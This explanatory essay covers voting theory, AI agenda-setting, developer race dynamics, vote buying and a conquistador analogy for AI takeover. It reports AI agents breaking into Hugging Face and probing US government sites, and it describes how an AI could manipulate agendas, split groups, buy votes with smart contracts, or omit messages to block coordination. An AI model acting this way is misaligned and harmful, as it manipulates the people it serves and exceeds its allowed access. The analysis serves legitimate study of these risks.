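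These replies make it unlikely that an AI system could lead a parliament wherever it liked just by reordering votes. They are weaker against an agenda setter who also writes the options. Mackie's evidence concerns options that came to a vote, few of which were designed to produce a cycle. Any division of a fixed sum can lose to another division, and someone who can draft thousands of packages can search for the few that split a majority. Human agenda setters already seem to benefit from their position. Ali and colleagues cite evidence that committee chairs in the US Congress have disproportionate influence over policy, and that interest groups give more money to legislators with procedural authority.

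### Does the difficulty of the calculation protect elections?

Rigging a vote takes calculation, and Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proposed using this as a defence in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election* (1989). They described a voting rule under which anyone can work out the winner quickly, but a voter who wants to manipulate the result must solve an *NP-complete* problem, even if she knows everyone else's preferences. No known method solves every large case of such a problem in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. However, they also found that many standard voting rules are easy to manipulate. In *How Hard Is It to Control an Election?* (1987), they found that the people who run elections could control some voting rules in principle but not in practice, because the calculation takes too long, while other rules are vulnerable.

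The difficulty of computing how to manipulate a vote was weak protection long before modern AI. NP-completeness concerns how hard the worst cases become as the number of candidates grows. With five candidates, a voter can submit only 120 different rankings and could test them all. With ten, there are about 3.6 million, which is still easy for a computer. Manipulators also don't have to solve the hardest cases. Ehud Friedgut, Gil Kalai and Noam Nisan proved in 2008 that for three candidates, under any rule that treats the candidates alike and isn't close to a dictatorship, even a random misstatement by a random voter has a non-negligible chance of producing a result that voter prefers.

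The more important protection is that manipulators rarely know how everyone else will vote, and finding out takes more effort than most decisions are worth. If a parish council of seven members has ten options, a chair who wants to plan the order of votes needs to predict how each member would choose between each of the 45 pairs, which makes 315 predictions. No one would hire a strategist for that. An AI model could make the predictions from old minutes and emails, then test all 1.8 million distinct orders. AI could therefore bring manipulation to thousands of small bodies that used to be safe because manipulating them took too much effort.

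Prediction errors would compound, though. If the chair can predict each majority vote with 90 per cent accuracy, and her errors are independent, all nine votes in a ten-option agenda will go as planned only 39 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for an agenda with three votes. An AI-assisted chair would probably prefer a short agenda with carefully written options to a long one.

### Where AI could hold agenda power

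An AI system has no formal right to put a motion to a legislature or a board, but people who have that right already ask AI to write for them. Congressional staff use Claude and ChatGPT to draft bills, and the lawyers who correct the drafts complain that it takes longer than writing bills themselves (Stan, 2026, *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write*). *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol* (Moon, 2026) relays a Politico report that error-riddled drafts are overwhelming the office that handles them. NSPR reported in December 2026 that a California lawmaker wants to stop the use of AI to write state laws. There is no sign that bad drafts steer anyone, but better ones could have more influence, because members tend to debate a few prominent clauses and leave the rest unchanged.

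AI models also choose how to combine people's preferences, usually without mentioning it. In *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, Du (2026) gave three recent models two users' ratings of five options and asked for a joint recommendation. In one case, the first user gave option C one point and option D four, while the second gave C nine and D four. C has the higher total, but D leaves nobody very unhappy. When these two criteria favoured different options, the models still recommended a single option 93 to 98 per cent of the time. When the users let the model decide how to combine the ratings in this example, GPT-5.6 Sol picked C and Claude Sonnet 5 picked D.

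The hospital board faced the same problem, except that here a model decides which question to ask. Du also found an easy remedy, though it requires users to know that there is a choice to make. When users said they wanted to make this choice themselves, the models almost always explained the alternatives and asked which they preferred. Only one of 3,600 responses in the disputed cases went ahead with a recommendation.

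The best evidence that AI can shift a group's decision comes from a Google DeepMind study, *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026). In it, 879 people in groups of three helped divide $7,200 of real money among nine charities, and an AI model led some of the discussions. The model didn't significantly increase agreement, but it changed where some of the money went. One charity's average share was 5.5 percentage points lower under one style of facilitation than in groups without AI. Transcripts suggest that the model often restated participants' unusual proposals, which gave those proposals more weight. Nobody had told it to favour any charity, and participants generally preferred having it there.

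The analysis of these shifts was exploratory, so it needs repeating. It also doesn't show that groups chose something most of their members opposed, which outmanoeuvring them would require. Influence of this kind can be useful. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), groups with an AI facilitator picked the right candidate 56.5 per cent of the time, against 32.6 per cent for groups without one, although *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay et al., 2025) found no detectable effect on a similar task. A facilitator with this kind of influence could presumably also lead a group to a wrong answer.

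When thousands of people respond to a consultation, decision makers may read only a summary. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on writing such summaries, using a separate model trained on human ratings to score how well each summary captured each opinion. On a question about tariffs, the opinions of people who thought they held a minority view scored up to 0.08 lower than everyone else's, on a scale from 0 to 1. Randomly chosen groups of a similar size differed by only 0.001 or 0.002. Reordering the opinions given to the models made no meaningful difference, so an official couldn't have biased these summaries that way.

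A small bias could matter in US rulemaking, where federal agencies must consider public comments before they finalise a regulation. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) found that at least seven agencies report using AI to help analyse comments. The researchers collected 42.3 million comments and found that comments affect the rules. Where agencies added a provision, they took wording directly from 26 per cent of the related comments. When the researchers asked AI models how proposed rules should change, the models' suggestions matched up to 68 per cent of the points made by government bodies, but as few as 26 per cent of those made by labour unions. Models may be fairer when summarising other people's comments than when proposing changes themselves. But if an agency asked a model for a list of possible changes, the list would probably include few that unions wanted, and staff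 choosing from it couldn't pick the changes it left out.

It may be hard to tell afterwards that AI has influenced a group, because the resulting consensus can look like one that people reached by themselves. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) reports that groups with certain proportions of AI participants converged strongly on wording that was more abstract and drew less on human experience. People in those groups also resisted AI-written wording less.

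One safeguard is to divide control of the agenda among the participants. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a system that gives each participant an AI representative. The representatives propose statements and rank each other's, and a voting rule picks the winner. The paper compares this with having one model read all the opinions and write a single statement, which gives that model control of the whole agenda. Dividing control helps less if all the representatives are copies of the same model, because they may overlook the same options.

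AI systems that make decisions together have these problems too. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) includes a set-up in which AI agents rank one another's answers and vote. Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem apply to any voters whose rankings can differ, human or software. A person who chose the order of votes could lead three AI agents with Ann, Ben and Cath's rankings in a circle just as easily. Agents with identical rankings would avoid this, since their votes can't form a cycle. Greater intelligence wouldn't be enough, because the voters who end up sharing three units between them can already foresee every step.

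## Why do rivals keep racing when many of them want to slow down?

AI could outpace institutions without outwitting anyone if the companies building it fail to slow down together. In 2026 the heads of several companies that build the most capable AI models said publicly that progress should be slower, but their companies kept competing. They are in a similar position to neighbours who all want their potholed lane repaired but don't want to pay for it. Social scientists have spent sixty years working out when groups in this position manage to cooperate.

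### Olson's pessimism and Ostrom's villages

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that people with a shared interest often don't act on it, especially in large groups. Suppose an industry could win a tariff worth £10 million by spending £1 million on lobbying. If three equal firms make up the industry, each would gain about £3.3 million, so any of them would be willing to pay for the lobbying alone. None would do so in an industry of a hundred equal firms, because each would gain only £100,000. Olson thought that large groups succeed only through compulsion or through benefits reserved for contributors, as when a trade union gives legal help only to its members.

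Olson's argument depends on how much of the benefit each party receives, so the small number of frontier developers is less encouraging than it sounds. A developer that slows down bears the full cost in lost sales, while the extra safety is spread over eight billion people, which makes it more like one of the hundred firms than one of the three.

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, collected cases in which ordinary people had solved such problems, sometimes for centuries. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she describes the Swiss village of Törbel, where a rule from 1517 lets each household graze only as many cows on the shared alp as it can feed through the winter, which neighbours can check by counting cows. In Alanya in Turkey, about a hundred fishers fought over the best spots until they began drawing lots for starting positions and moving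 one spot along each day. The rule needs no inspectors, because a fisher whose turn it is at a good spot will notice anyone else fishing there.

The arrangements that lasted had much in common. Everyone knew who belonged to the group and what they were sharing. The rules suited local conditions, and the people bound by them could help change them. Members monitored each other or chose monitors who answered to them. Penalties started small and grew with repeated offences, disputes were easy to settle, and the state left the group free to organise itself. Larger systems were made up of smaller ones that ran their own affairs. In 2010 Michael Cox and two colleagues reviewed 91 later studies and found good support for these conditions. But Ostrom's villagers also had two advantages that AI developers lack. They expected their grandchildren to be neighbours, and their pastures changed slowly.

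### Two games that look alike

Suppose two developers must each choose between restraint and racing, without knowing what the other will do. Each gets 4 if both restrain themselves and 1 if both race, and a developer that restrains itself alone gets 0. What happens depends on how much a developer gets by racing alone:

| Your choice | Rival restrains itself | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain yourself | 4 | 0 |
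| Race, if racing alone pays 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Race, if racing alone pays 3 | 3 | 1 |

If racing alone yields 5, the developers are in a *prisoner's dilemma*. Each gains one more unit by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and get 1 each when they could have had 4 each by holding back. Trust doesn't help, because a developer that is certain its rival will hold back still does better by racing.

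Racing alone might yield only 3, because a disaster would hit the racer too. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Mutual restraint is now stable, because neither developer gains by abandoning it alone. Mutual racing is also stable, so each developer has to decide how far to trust the other. If a developer thinks its rival will restrain itself with probability *p*, it can expect 4*p* from restraint and 3*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing, so restraint is better when *p* is above one half.

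In a stag hunt, verification therefore works without punishment, because inspectors who can confirm that the rival has stopped provide the missing trust. In a prisoner's dilemma, inspection helps only if a side caught racing faces consequences. A penalty of 2 for racing alone would reduce its payoff from 5 to 3 and turn the dilemma into a stag hunt.

Repeated choices can also create a penalty for cheating. Suppose two developers decide each month whether to hold back or race, and each will race permanently once it catches the other cheating. A cheater gains 1 for each month before its rival notices, then loses 3 for each month afterwards. If the rival notices after one month, the cheater is worse off within another month. If the rival takes a year to notice, the cheater gains 12, which four months of lost cooperation would cancel out. But a year's secret lead in AI might settle the race,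 and then the rival could no longer retaliate. For the penalty to deter cheating, verification has to detect it before the cheater's lead becomes decisive.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice*, a paper Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman first circulated in 2013, models how much safety competing teams would give up. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *m*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI. That AI is safe with a probability equal to the winner's chosen level of safety, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, teams consider a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

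If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of *m*/(*ne*), or 1 if that is smaller. More teams therefore mean less safety. A team benefits from its own precautions only if it wins, and it wins less often when it has more rivals. With *m* = 2 and *e* = 1, the model gives these risks of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
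| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Enmity strongly affects the risk. For five teams that don't know anyone's capability, including their own, halving enmity cuts the risk from 60 per cent to 20. Adding teams has a less consistent effect. If rivals hardly mind losing and each knows its own capability, an additional team can slightly reduce the risk, because the winner is likely to be more capable and can take more precautions without losing.

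The paper's most surprising finding is that the danger tends to increase when teams know each other's capability. When they all have this knowledge and enmity is at its maximum, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows, and two level teams take none. Today's developers are probably closer to full knowledge than to none, because they can see each other's published test scores. The finding is compatible with the case for verification, since inspectors would establish how careful rivals are being, whereas teams in the model learn how capable their rivals are. The model also leaves out agreements and assumes a single winner, so it describes what an agreement would have to prevent.

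### One developer can be enough to spoil it

In a 1983 paper, the economist Jack Hirshleifer imagined a low-lying island where each resident builds a sea wall along their own stretch of coast, and the sea comes in over the lowest one. He called this kind of protection a *weakest-link* good, because the smallest contribution determines how much everyone gets. AI restraint is similar if any developer that carries on can cause the disaster the others stopped to avoid.

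A slowdown that depends on every developer holding back becomes more fragile as the number of developers grows. If each of six developers independently holds back with probability 0.95, the chance that all of them do is 0.95⁶, or about 74 per cent. With twenty developers, it falls to about 36 per cent. To bring it back to 74 per cent, each of the twenty would have to hold back with probability of about 0.985.

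On Hirshleifer's island, a resident who builds a low wall floods their own land along with everyone else's, so nobody gains by leaving the work to others. The residents are in a stag hunt, where the obstacle to cooperation is a lack of confidence in one another. John Van Huyck and two colleagues tested this in 1990 with groups whose payments depended on the lowest effort any member chose. Groups of 14 to 16 fell to the lowest possible effort within ten rounds, while nearly all pairs who kept the same partner learned to choose the highest. A pact among two or three leading developers may therefore be much easier to keep than one among twenty.

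AI doesn't fit the weakest-link picture exactly. Developers watch each other, so their decisions aren't independent. A company a year behind also does little extra harm by continuing while the leaders pause, at least until it catches up, so the leaders' head start limits how long they can safely pause.

### Asking for a way to slow down

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a way to coordinate a pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark argue that AI may become able to build its own successors, and that the world should have the option to slow down before it does. They expect Anthropic would slow or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. A company in a stag hunt would say this sincerely,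 but a company in a prisoner's dilemma could also say it in the hope that the others would stop first, so the statement alone isn't enough to tell which game Anthropic thinks it is in.

Favaro and Clark acknowledge that a coordinated pause would be difficult. Well-funded developers in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, after agreeing what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and a developer that carried on in secret could take the lead. The equipment and trust behind the treaties that limited missiles took decades to build up. A single company could pause immediately, but Favaro and Clark think this would mainly change who is in front.

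US competition law adds a problem that neither game includes. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts ordinarily condemn agreements between competitors to limit output, whatever the competitors' reasons, and an agreement to stop developing products looks like one. The paper examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which evaluators test each new model for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses, and other developers hear of it and pause work on similar models. Everyone resumes once safeguards meet an agreed standard.

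The legal risk of coordinating a slowdown depends on what companies commit to. Companies that each decide independently to slow down under public pressure face little risk, because they have made no agreement. A formal pact carries the most risk, and separate contracts with a shared auditor fall somewhere in between. Features that would make a pause hold, such as notification, verification and consequences for cheating, would also prove that an unlawful agreement exists. A court might not accept safety as an excuse, since the Supreme Court once rejected engineers' argument that competitive bidding endangered the public. Companies that lost such a case would owe three times the damage they had caused.

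Felstead thinks regulators could issue guidance on safety agreements, but that a law would be cleaner. If Congress required developers to stop at specified danger levels, those that stopped would be obeying the law rather than conspiring. He doesn't want a general exemption from antitrust law, since companies could use it to hide ordinary collusion.

In late July, staff at the rival companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the United States to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It does not yet ask anyone to slow down. A copy from 29 July lists 1,171 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Axios reported that the count soon passed 1,200. The signatories are a small share of the workforce of companies as large as Google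 and Meta, but they include many of the people who direct the research.

One signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, wrote that the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. This matters in a stag hunt because developers who privately want to slow down need to know that their rivals do too. A 2023 open letter had called on all developers to stop large training runs for six months. It drew tens of thousands of signatures but, as Felstead notes, no laboratory paused. The 2026 statement came from inside the companies and called for coordination mechanisms rather than a promise. But signing required little sacrifice, so it is only weak evidence of what the signatories' employers would give up.

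### OpenAI slows down by itself

OpenAI stopped some of its work that summer without waiting for a pact. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it restricted research in which models could run code or reach the internet. On 7 August it said it would slow development of its next model, Astra, because it could not rule out that the model had "critical" cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

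Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. New monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models.

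OpenAI faced these costs when investors were disappointed with its second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion, compared with more than $11.5 billion at Anthropic (Liu, 2026, *OpenAI Suspends Frontier Model Training for Two Weeks*, Yicai). Some online commenters suspected that a "safety pause" could be an excuse for a training run that was going badly. Outsiders had no way to check, so a rival could not safely have relied on the pause.

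In a strict prisoner's dilemma, OpenAI would not have slowed down. The most likely explanation is that it expected the next break-in by its own models to bring lawsuits, angry regulators and damage to its own systems, which made racing on less attractive than usual. OpenAI also gave up less than "pause" suggests. According to Liu, its chief executive, Sam Altman, still expected to release a new model soon and to delay only later ones. The episode shows that a developer will stop to repair its own safeguards, but OpenAI wasn't waiting for laws or other institutions to catch up.

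Nobody seems to have rushed to exploit the opening. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared August to a yellow flag in a motor race, when overtaking is forbidden, although the companies had no formal agreement. Several had recent safety failures of their own, so they may have been cautious for the same reasons as OpenAI rather than cooperating.

### September's agreement

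On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress. He warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet. Altman and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, agreed the same day, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026). *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another.

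Amodei also promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees to check safety procedures and report incidents, and Altman then did the same. This was more useful than the declarations because it moved towards the monitoring that Ostrom found in lasting arrangements. The companies had also privately discussed a new safety body, according to International Business Times' *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast Discussed Creating a New Safety Body* (2026). However, Huamani and Chan's *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI were both heading for potentially record-breaking share offerings, although OpenAI had postponed its own until after 2026.

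OpenAI paused training its newest models on 25 September, for the second time in three months, after its agents behaved unexpectedly on government websites. It said it would resume when it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again in future (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). ChatGPT kept running during the pause. Beijing Business Today's *OpenAI Pauses Frontier Model Training Again* (2026) adds that Anthropic, which had also had incidents, moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and paused non-essential training. The two companies slowed parts of their work at about the same time, though neither had made any promise to the other.

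The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers of safeguards: controls on models during training and use, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee at each company that oversees the other three. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

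The accord is voluntary. President Donald Trump called it morally binding, while Amodei called it only "a start". It meets Ostrom's conditions only in part, because it provides some monitoring and regular meetings but no penalties, and it doesn't cover developers outside the six companies. It also sets no limit on what anyone may build. That probably keeps it clear of competition law, but a company still gains almost as much by racing while others slow down. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes how, on the day of the signing, OpenAI launched a large set of new products and was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors.

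In October OpenAI resumed training, with tighter security and no internet access for its frontier models, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Altman described three industry proposals for pacing to employees, and The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted that he would struggle to get all the developers to agree on one.

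By December, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on measuring AI progress but not on when to slow down, according to Euronews' *Can OpenAI and Anthropic agree on when to slow down AI?* (2026). Any limit requires measurement, but measurement without a limit could make things worse, because teams in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model tend to take more risks as they learn more about one another's capabilities.

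### People who want the race to continue

Some participants race because they prefer to, not because they have failed to coordinate. Condon reports that after OpenAI's September pause, Trump said the United States was leading China "by a lot" and would not be "putting on brakes". That same week he had agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI dangers. A government that values a lead over China more than a slower pace is in neither a prisoner's dilemma nor a stag hunt. It would keep racing even if inspectors could prove that everyone else had stopped. Anthropic accepts part of this argument, since a slowdown that let the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe.

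Other critics fear that a slowdown would concentrate power. According to Berkowitz, the investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of arguing for concentrating technological and economic power in Anthropic. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed to sell shares days before its June proposal.

The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted by Willison (2026), suggested a test of sincerity: the company with the best model should stop using it for frontier research while letting everyone else use it. Howard thinks this would stop the frontier advancing without increasing the leader's power, although he would rather open AI up than slow it down. But a rival could use the model to overtake its maker, so the rule would have to bind each new leader.

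A slowdown also delays whatever good AI would do, and people waiting for a medical treatment may reasonably weigh that delay differently than a safety researcher would. Investors also have a lot to lose. Axios reports that about 40 per cent of the US stock market depends on expectations about AI.

An agreement to stop racing may benefit the racers but harm everyone else. Two shops that would both like to stop cutting prices are in a prisoner's dilemma, and competition law deliberately keeps them in it because their customers benefit from lower prices. Developers who want to slow down together therefore have to show that this would benefit the public as well as themselves.

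The two kinds of racing differ in what each party would do if it were sure the others would stop. Anthropic says it would expect to stop too, and many employees of its rivals want the means to make that possible. Trump appears to think the United States should press on even then. Better verification would help the developers trust each other, but it wouldn't resolve their disagreement with the White House.

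### Ozone and climate

Governments have overcome a worldwide problem of this kind at least once. In the 1970s scientists discovered that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer that shields people from ultraviolet light. Every country eventually agreed to give up CFCs under the Montreal Protocol of 1987. The world has since phased out about 99 per cent of the substances the protocol controls, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover by about 2040.

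Climate policy has gone much worse. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets only for richer countries. The United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, countries choose their own targets and face no penalty for missing them. Annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 60 per cent higher than in 1990.

Acting on the two problems had very different payoffs. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein cites an official estimate that giving up CFCs would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it some $1.4 trillion in benefits, even if no other country joined. The United States was therefore like one of Olson's three firms that would each pay the whole bill. Sunstein's figures for Kyoto were a cost of $325 billion and benefits of $12 billion, though later research on climate damage would make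 the comparison less lopsided.

The Montreal Protocol also gave other countries reasons to join. It restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and a fund helped poorer members pay for substitutes. The economist Scott Barrett argues that once enough countries had joined, the trade restrictions made it better for the rest to join, turning a prisoner's dilemma into something like a stag hunt.

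Limiting AI resembles limiting CFCs in that there are few producers, and their own products can harm them. But as with cutting carbon emissions, each party would give up a lot of money, and AI developers have no substitute to sell, as chemical companies did for CFCs. Controls on advanced chips could serve as the trade restriction, if countries that accepted a verified limit could buy the chips and others could not. In September Anthropic's public policy chief called for blocking sales of the most advanced chips to adversaries such as China, but did not offer to lift the ban for a country that joined a slowdown. Without that offer, a ban might preserve the American lead, but it gives China no reason to stop racing.

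## How can one strategist exploit a divided group?

An agenda setter needs a position inside the group, but an outsider can also get its way by bargaining separately with people who would do better if they stuck together. *Divide and Conquer* (Posner, Spier and Vermeule, 2009) analyses this using the stag hunt and the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the same games that describe developers who might slow down. It adds a third party who loses if the players cooperate, and who can disrupt their communication, bribe some of them or penalise those who cooperate. Employers have used all three methods against trade unions.

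### Buying off a few customers

Suppose three hospitals buy their records software from one company. A cheaper rival would save each hospital £9 million, but it will enter the market only if at least two of them are free to buy from it. Staying the only supplier is worth £8 million per hospital to the company, or £24 million in all, so it offers the hospitals money to promise never to buy from anyone else.

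If the hospitals trust one another, each will refuse anything below £9 million, and paying all three that much would cost more than the monopoly is worth. But a hospital that expects the other two to sign loses nothing by signing too, so mutual doubt could lead all three to sign for a token sum. Eric Rasmusen, Mark Ramseyer and John Wiley described this problem in 1991. Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston later showed that a company can succeed without this doubt if it can make different offers to different customers. It can pay two hospitals just over £9 million each, offer the third nothing, and still make a profit of almost £6 million.

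The company does even better by approaching the hospitals one at a time. The first knows that if it refuses, the company can still afford to buy the other two. It would gain nothing by refusing, so it signs for a token sum. The second hospital reasons the same way about the third. The company pays almost nothing to keep its monopoly because the hospitals know it could pay much more.

This works only in certain markets. Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (2000), replying to Segal and Whinston in *Naked Exclusion*, maintain that such contracts normally cost too much to be profitable. In an experiment also titled *Naked Exclusion*, Landeo and Spier (2009) found that letting buyers talk to each other protected them when the seller had to offer everyone the same terms. When the seller could treat buyers differently, talking made things worse for them, and sellers tried to divide them more often. Secret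 offers also weakened the seller, presumably because a buyer who can't see that others have accepted has less reason to accept.

Having more time doesn't necessarily save a group. Genicot and Ray (2003), in *Contracts and Externalities*, consider an outsider making offers to people whose alternatives get worse as others sign up, as when each shop that leaves a high street for an online marketplace makes the street less attractive to shoppers. They assume these people never fail to coordinate, but the outsider still wins by making good offers to some of them, then much worse offers to the rest, one by one. If the outsider can keep coming back, the rest can delay but eventually give in.

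To exploit a divided group, a strategist has to choose a different offer for each person and the right moment to make it. The work this takes has probably protected large groups from such exploitation, much as the effort of predicting votes has protected parish councils. An AI system could carry out thousands of negotiations at once, but it would still need something to offer.

### Buying five votes for 5p

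An outsider can sometimes buy a committee's decision for almost nothing, as Dal Bó (2007) showed in *Bribing Voters*. Suppose five members will each lose £10 if a measure passes, and three yes votes are enough to pass it. A buyer promises each member £11 for a yes vote that decides the result and 1p for a yes vote that doesn't. Each member then faces these possibilities:

| Yes votes among the other four | You vote no | You vote yes |
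|---|---|---|
| None or one: the measure fails anyway | £0 | Gain 1p |
| Two: your vote decides | £0 | Gain £1 |
| Three or four: the measure passes anyway | Lose £10 | Lose £9.99 |

Voting yes is better in every row, so all five members do it. No single vote then decides the result, so the buyer pays only 5p in total. The members lose almost £50 between them, even if the buyer gains only £1. A single decision-maker would have refused any offer below £10, so here a committee is easier to corrupt than an individual. Talking doesn't help the members, because one who has promised to vote no still gains a penny by voting yes. The scheme also works on larger committees, under any voting rule that doesn't require unanimity.

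But for this to work, the members must believe that the buyer would pay £33 if exactly three of them voted yes. The buyer must be able to see how each member voted, and the members must be unable to make a binding pact. They must also care only about the result, not about how they themselves vote.

A secret ballot prevents the buyer from paying extra for decisive votes. The buyer can still promise members money if the measure passes, but Dal Bó calculates that it must then fully compensate a majority, which here means paying three members just over £10 each. Secrecy raises the price from 5p to just over £30, which a buyer who would gain £40 could still pay and make a profit.

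Bribery law makes the promises harder to believe, since no court will enforce them. Every member who receives an offer could also report it. A penny is little reward for risking punishment, since even a one-in-a-million chance of a £100,000 fine means an expected loss of 10p.

Public voting can protect a legislature if constituents punish members who vote badly. Suppose a yes vote costs each member £4 in lost support. The buyer must then pay each member just over £4, whether or not their vote is decisive, so buying the four votes needed to ensure that no single vote is decisive costs just over £16. Dal Bó favours secrecy in general elections, where voters answer only to themselves, and public votes in legislatures with well-informed constituents. Political parties can also help by enforcing pacts among their members.

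Real bribes are larger, but a briber can use the same reasoning to pay less. *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* shows that bribing more members than necessary makes each vote less likely to matter, so members will sell their votes for less, even if they coordinate. The paper uses this to explain how the American union leader Jimmy Hoffa used bribes. A court convicted Hoffa of jury tampering in 1964, after an associate, Edward Partin, testified against him.

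Online organisations that vote with digital tokens lack some of these protections. Their votes are often public, and a program can hold the bribe money and pay it out automatically, so voters don't have to trust the buyer. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, described such an attack in 2015. An AI system with cryptocurrency might be able to carry it out without a bank account or a human accomplice.

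### Why resistance needs common knowledge

A group may be able to defeat an outsider if its members refuse together, but each member needs to know that the others will refuse. The political scientist Michael Chwe showed in 1999 that this kind of cooperation depends heavily on who knows what about whom. Suppose Ann, Ben, Cath and Dan run four departments, and each will defy a harmful instruction only if at least three of the four do. They sit in that order around a square table, and each has privately told their two neighbours that they are willing. Everyone knows who has talked to whom.

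Ann knows that she, Ben and Dan are willing to act, and three people would be enough. But she hasn't talked to Cath, who sits opposite her. If Cath is unwilling, Ben knows of only two willing people, himself and Ann, and will keep quiet. So Ann can't count on Ben, and the others reason the same way. As a result, nobody acts, even though all four are willing.

Those four conversations would have been enough if Ann, Ben and Cath had all talked to one another and Dan had talked only to Cath. Ann, Ben and Cath would then each know that the other two were willing, and that the other two knew this as well. They would have common knowledge and could act without Dan.

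A strategist can stop a group from acting without changing anyone's mind about the issue. Suppose five colleagues will each refuse an order only if they think the other four will probably refuse. If each is 95 per cent sure that any given colleague will refuse, and treats the decisions as independent, each puts the chance that all four will refuse at 81 per cent. A rumour that lowers their confidence in each colleague to 80 per cent reduces that estimate to 41 per cent, so they give in.

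Some governments appear to use censorship to keep people from organising. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found in 2013 that Chinese censors left up a lot of harsh criticism of the state but deleted posts that might lead people to act together. An AI assistant that summarised a group's messages could do something similar by leaving out the one in which a colleague offered support. The group could get around this by meeting in person.

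### What the conquistadors show

Small forces have sometimes beaten far larger societies by recruiting allies among them. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) gives three examples. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men to conquer an empire of several million. Two years later, he made his final assault on its capital with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies. Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca empire with 168 soldiers in 1532, during a civil war, and captured its emperor. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand European soldiers, had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal by 1513.

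Kokotajlo concludes that an AI system might take over without an overwhelming technological advantage if it were somewhat better than its opponents at strategy and diplomacy. He imagines people with AI advisers defeating other people, then discovering that the advisers are in charge.

The local allies are the most convincing part of the analogy. The Tlaxcalans joined Cortés because they wanted to be rid of the Aztecs, and a few hundred strangers must have looked like the smaller threat. The Spanish later broke their treaties with the Tlaxcalans. A government that gave an AI system control of its defences to get ahead of a rival might be making the same mistake.

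Other parts of the comparison are weaker. Smallpox killed many people in Mexico before the final assault, and a plague had struck the Incas. Kokotajlo at first conceded that such conquests might require a period of chaos, but took this back after reading more history. He notes that Afonso had no help from plague or civil war. Steel armour, horses and guns also helped the Spanish, whereas an AI system would have to get its weapons from people or take them. The Aztecs had never met Europeans before, while AI developers can test their systems and read much of what those systems write.

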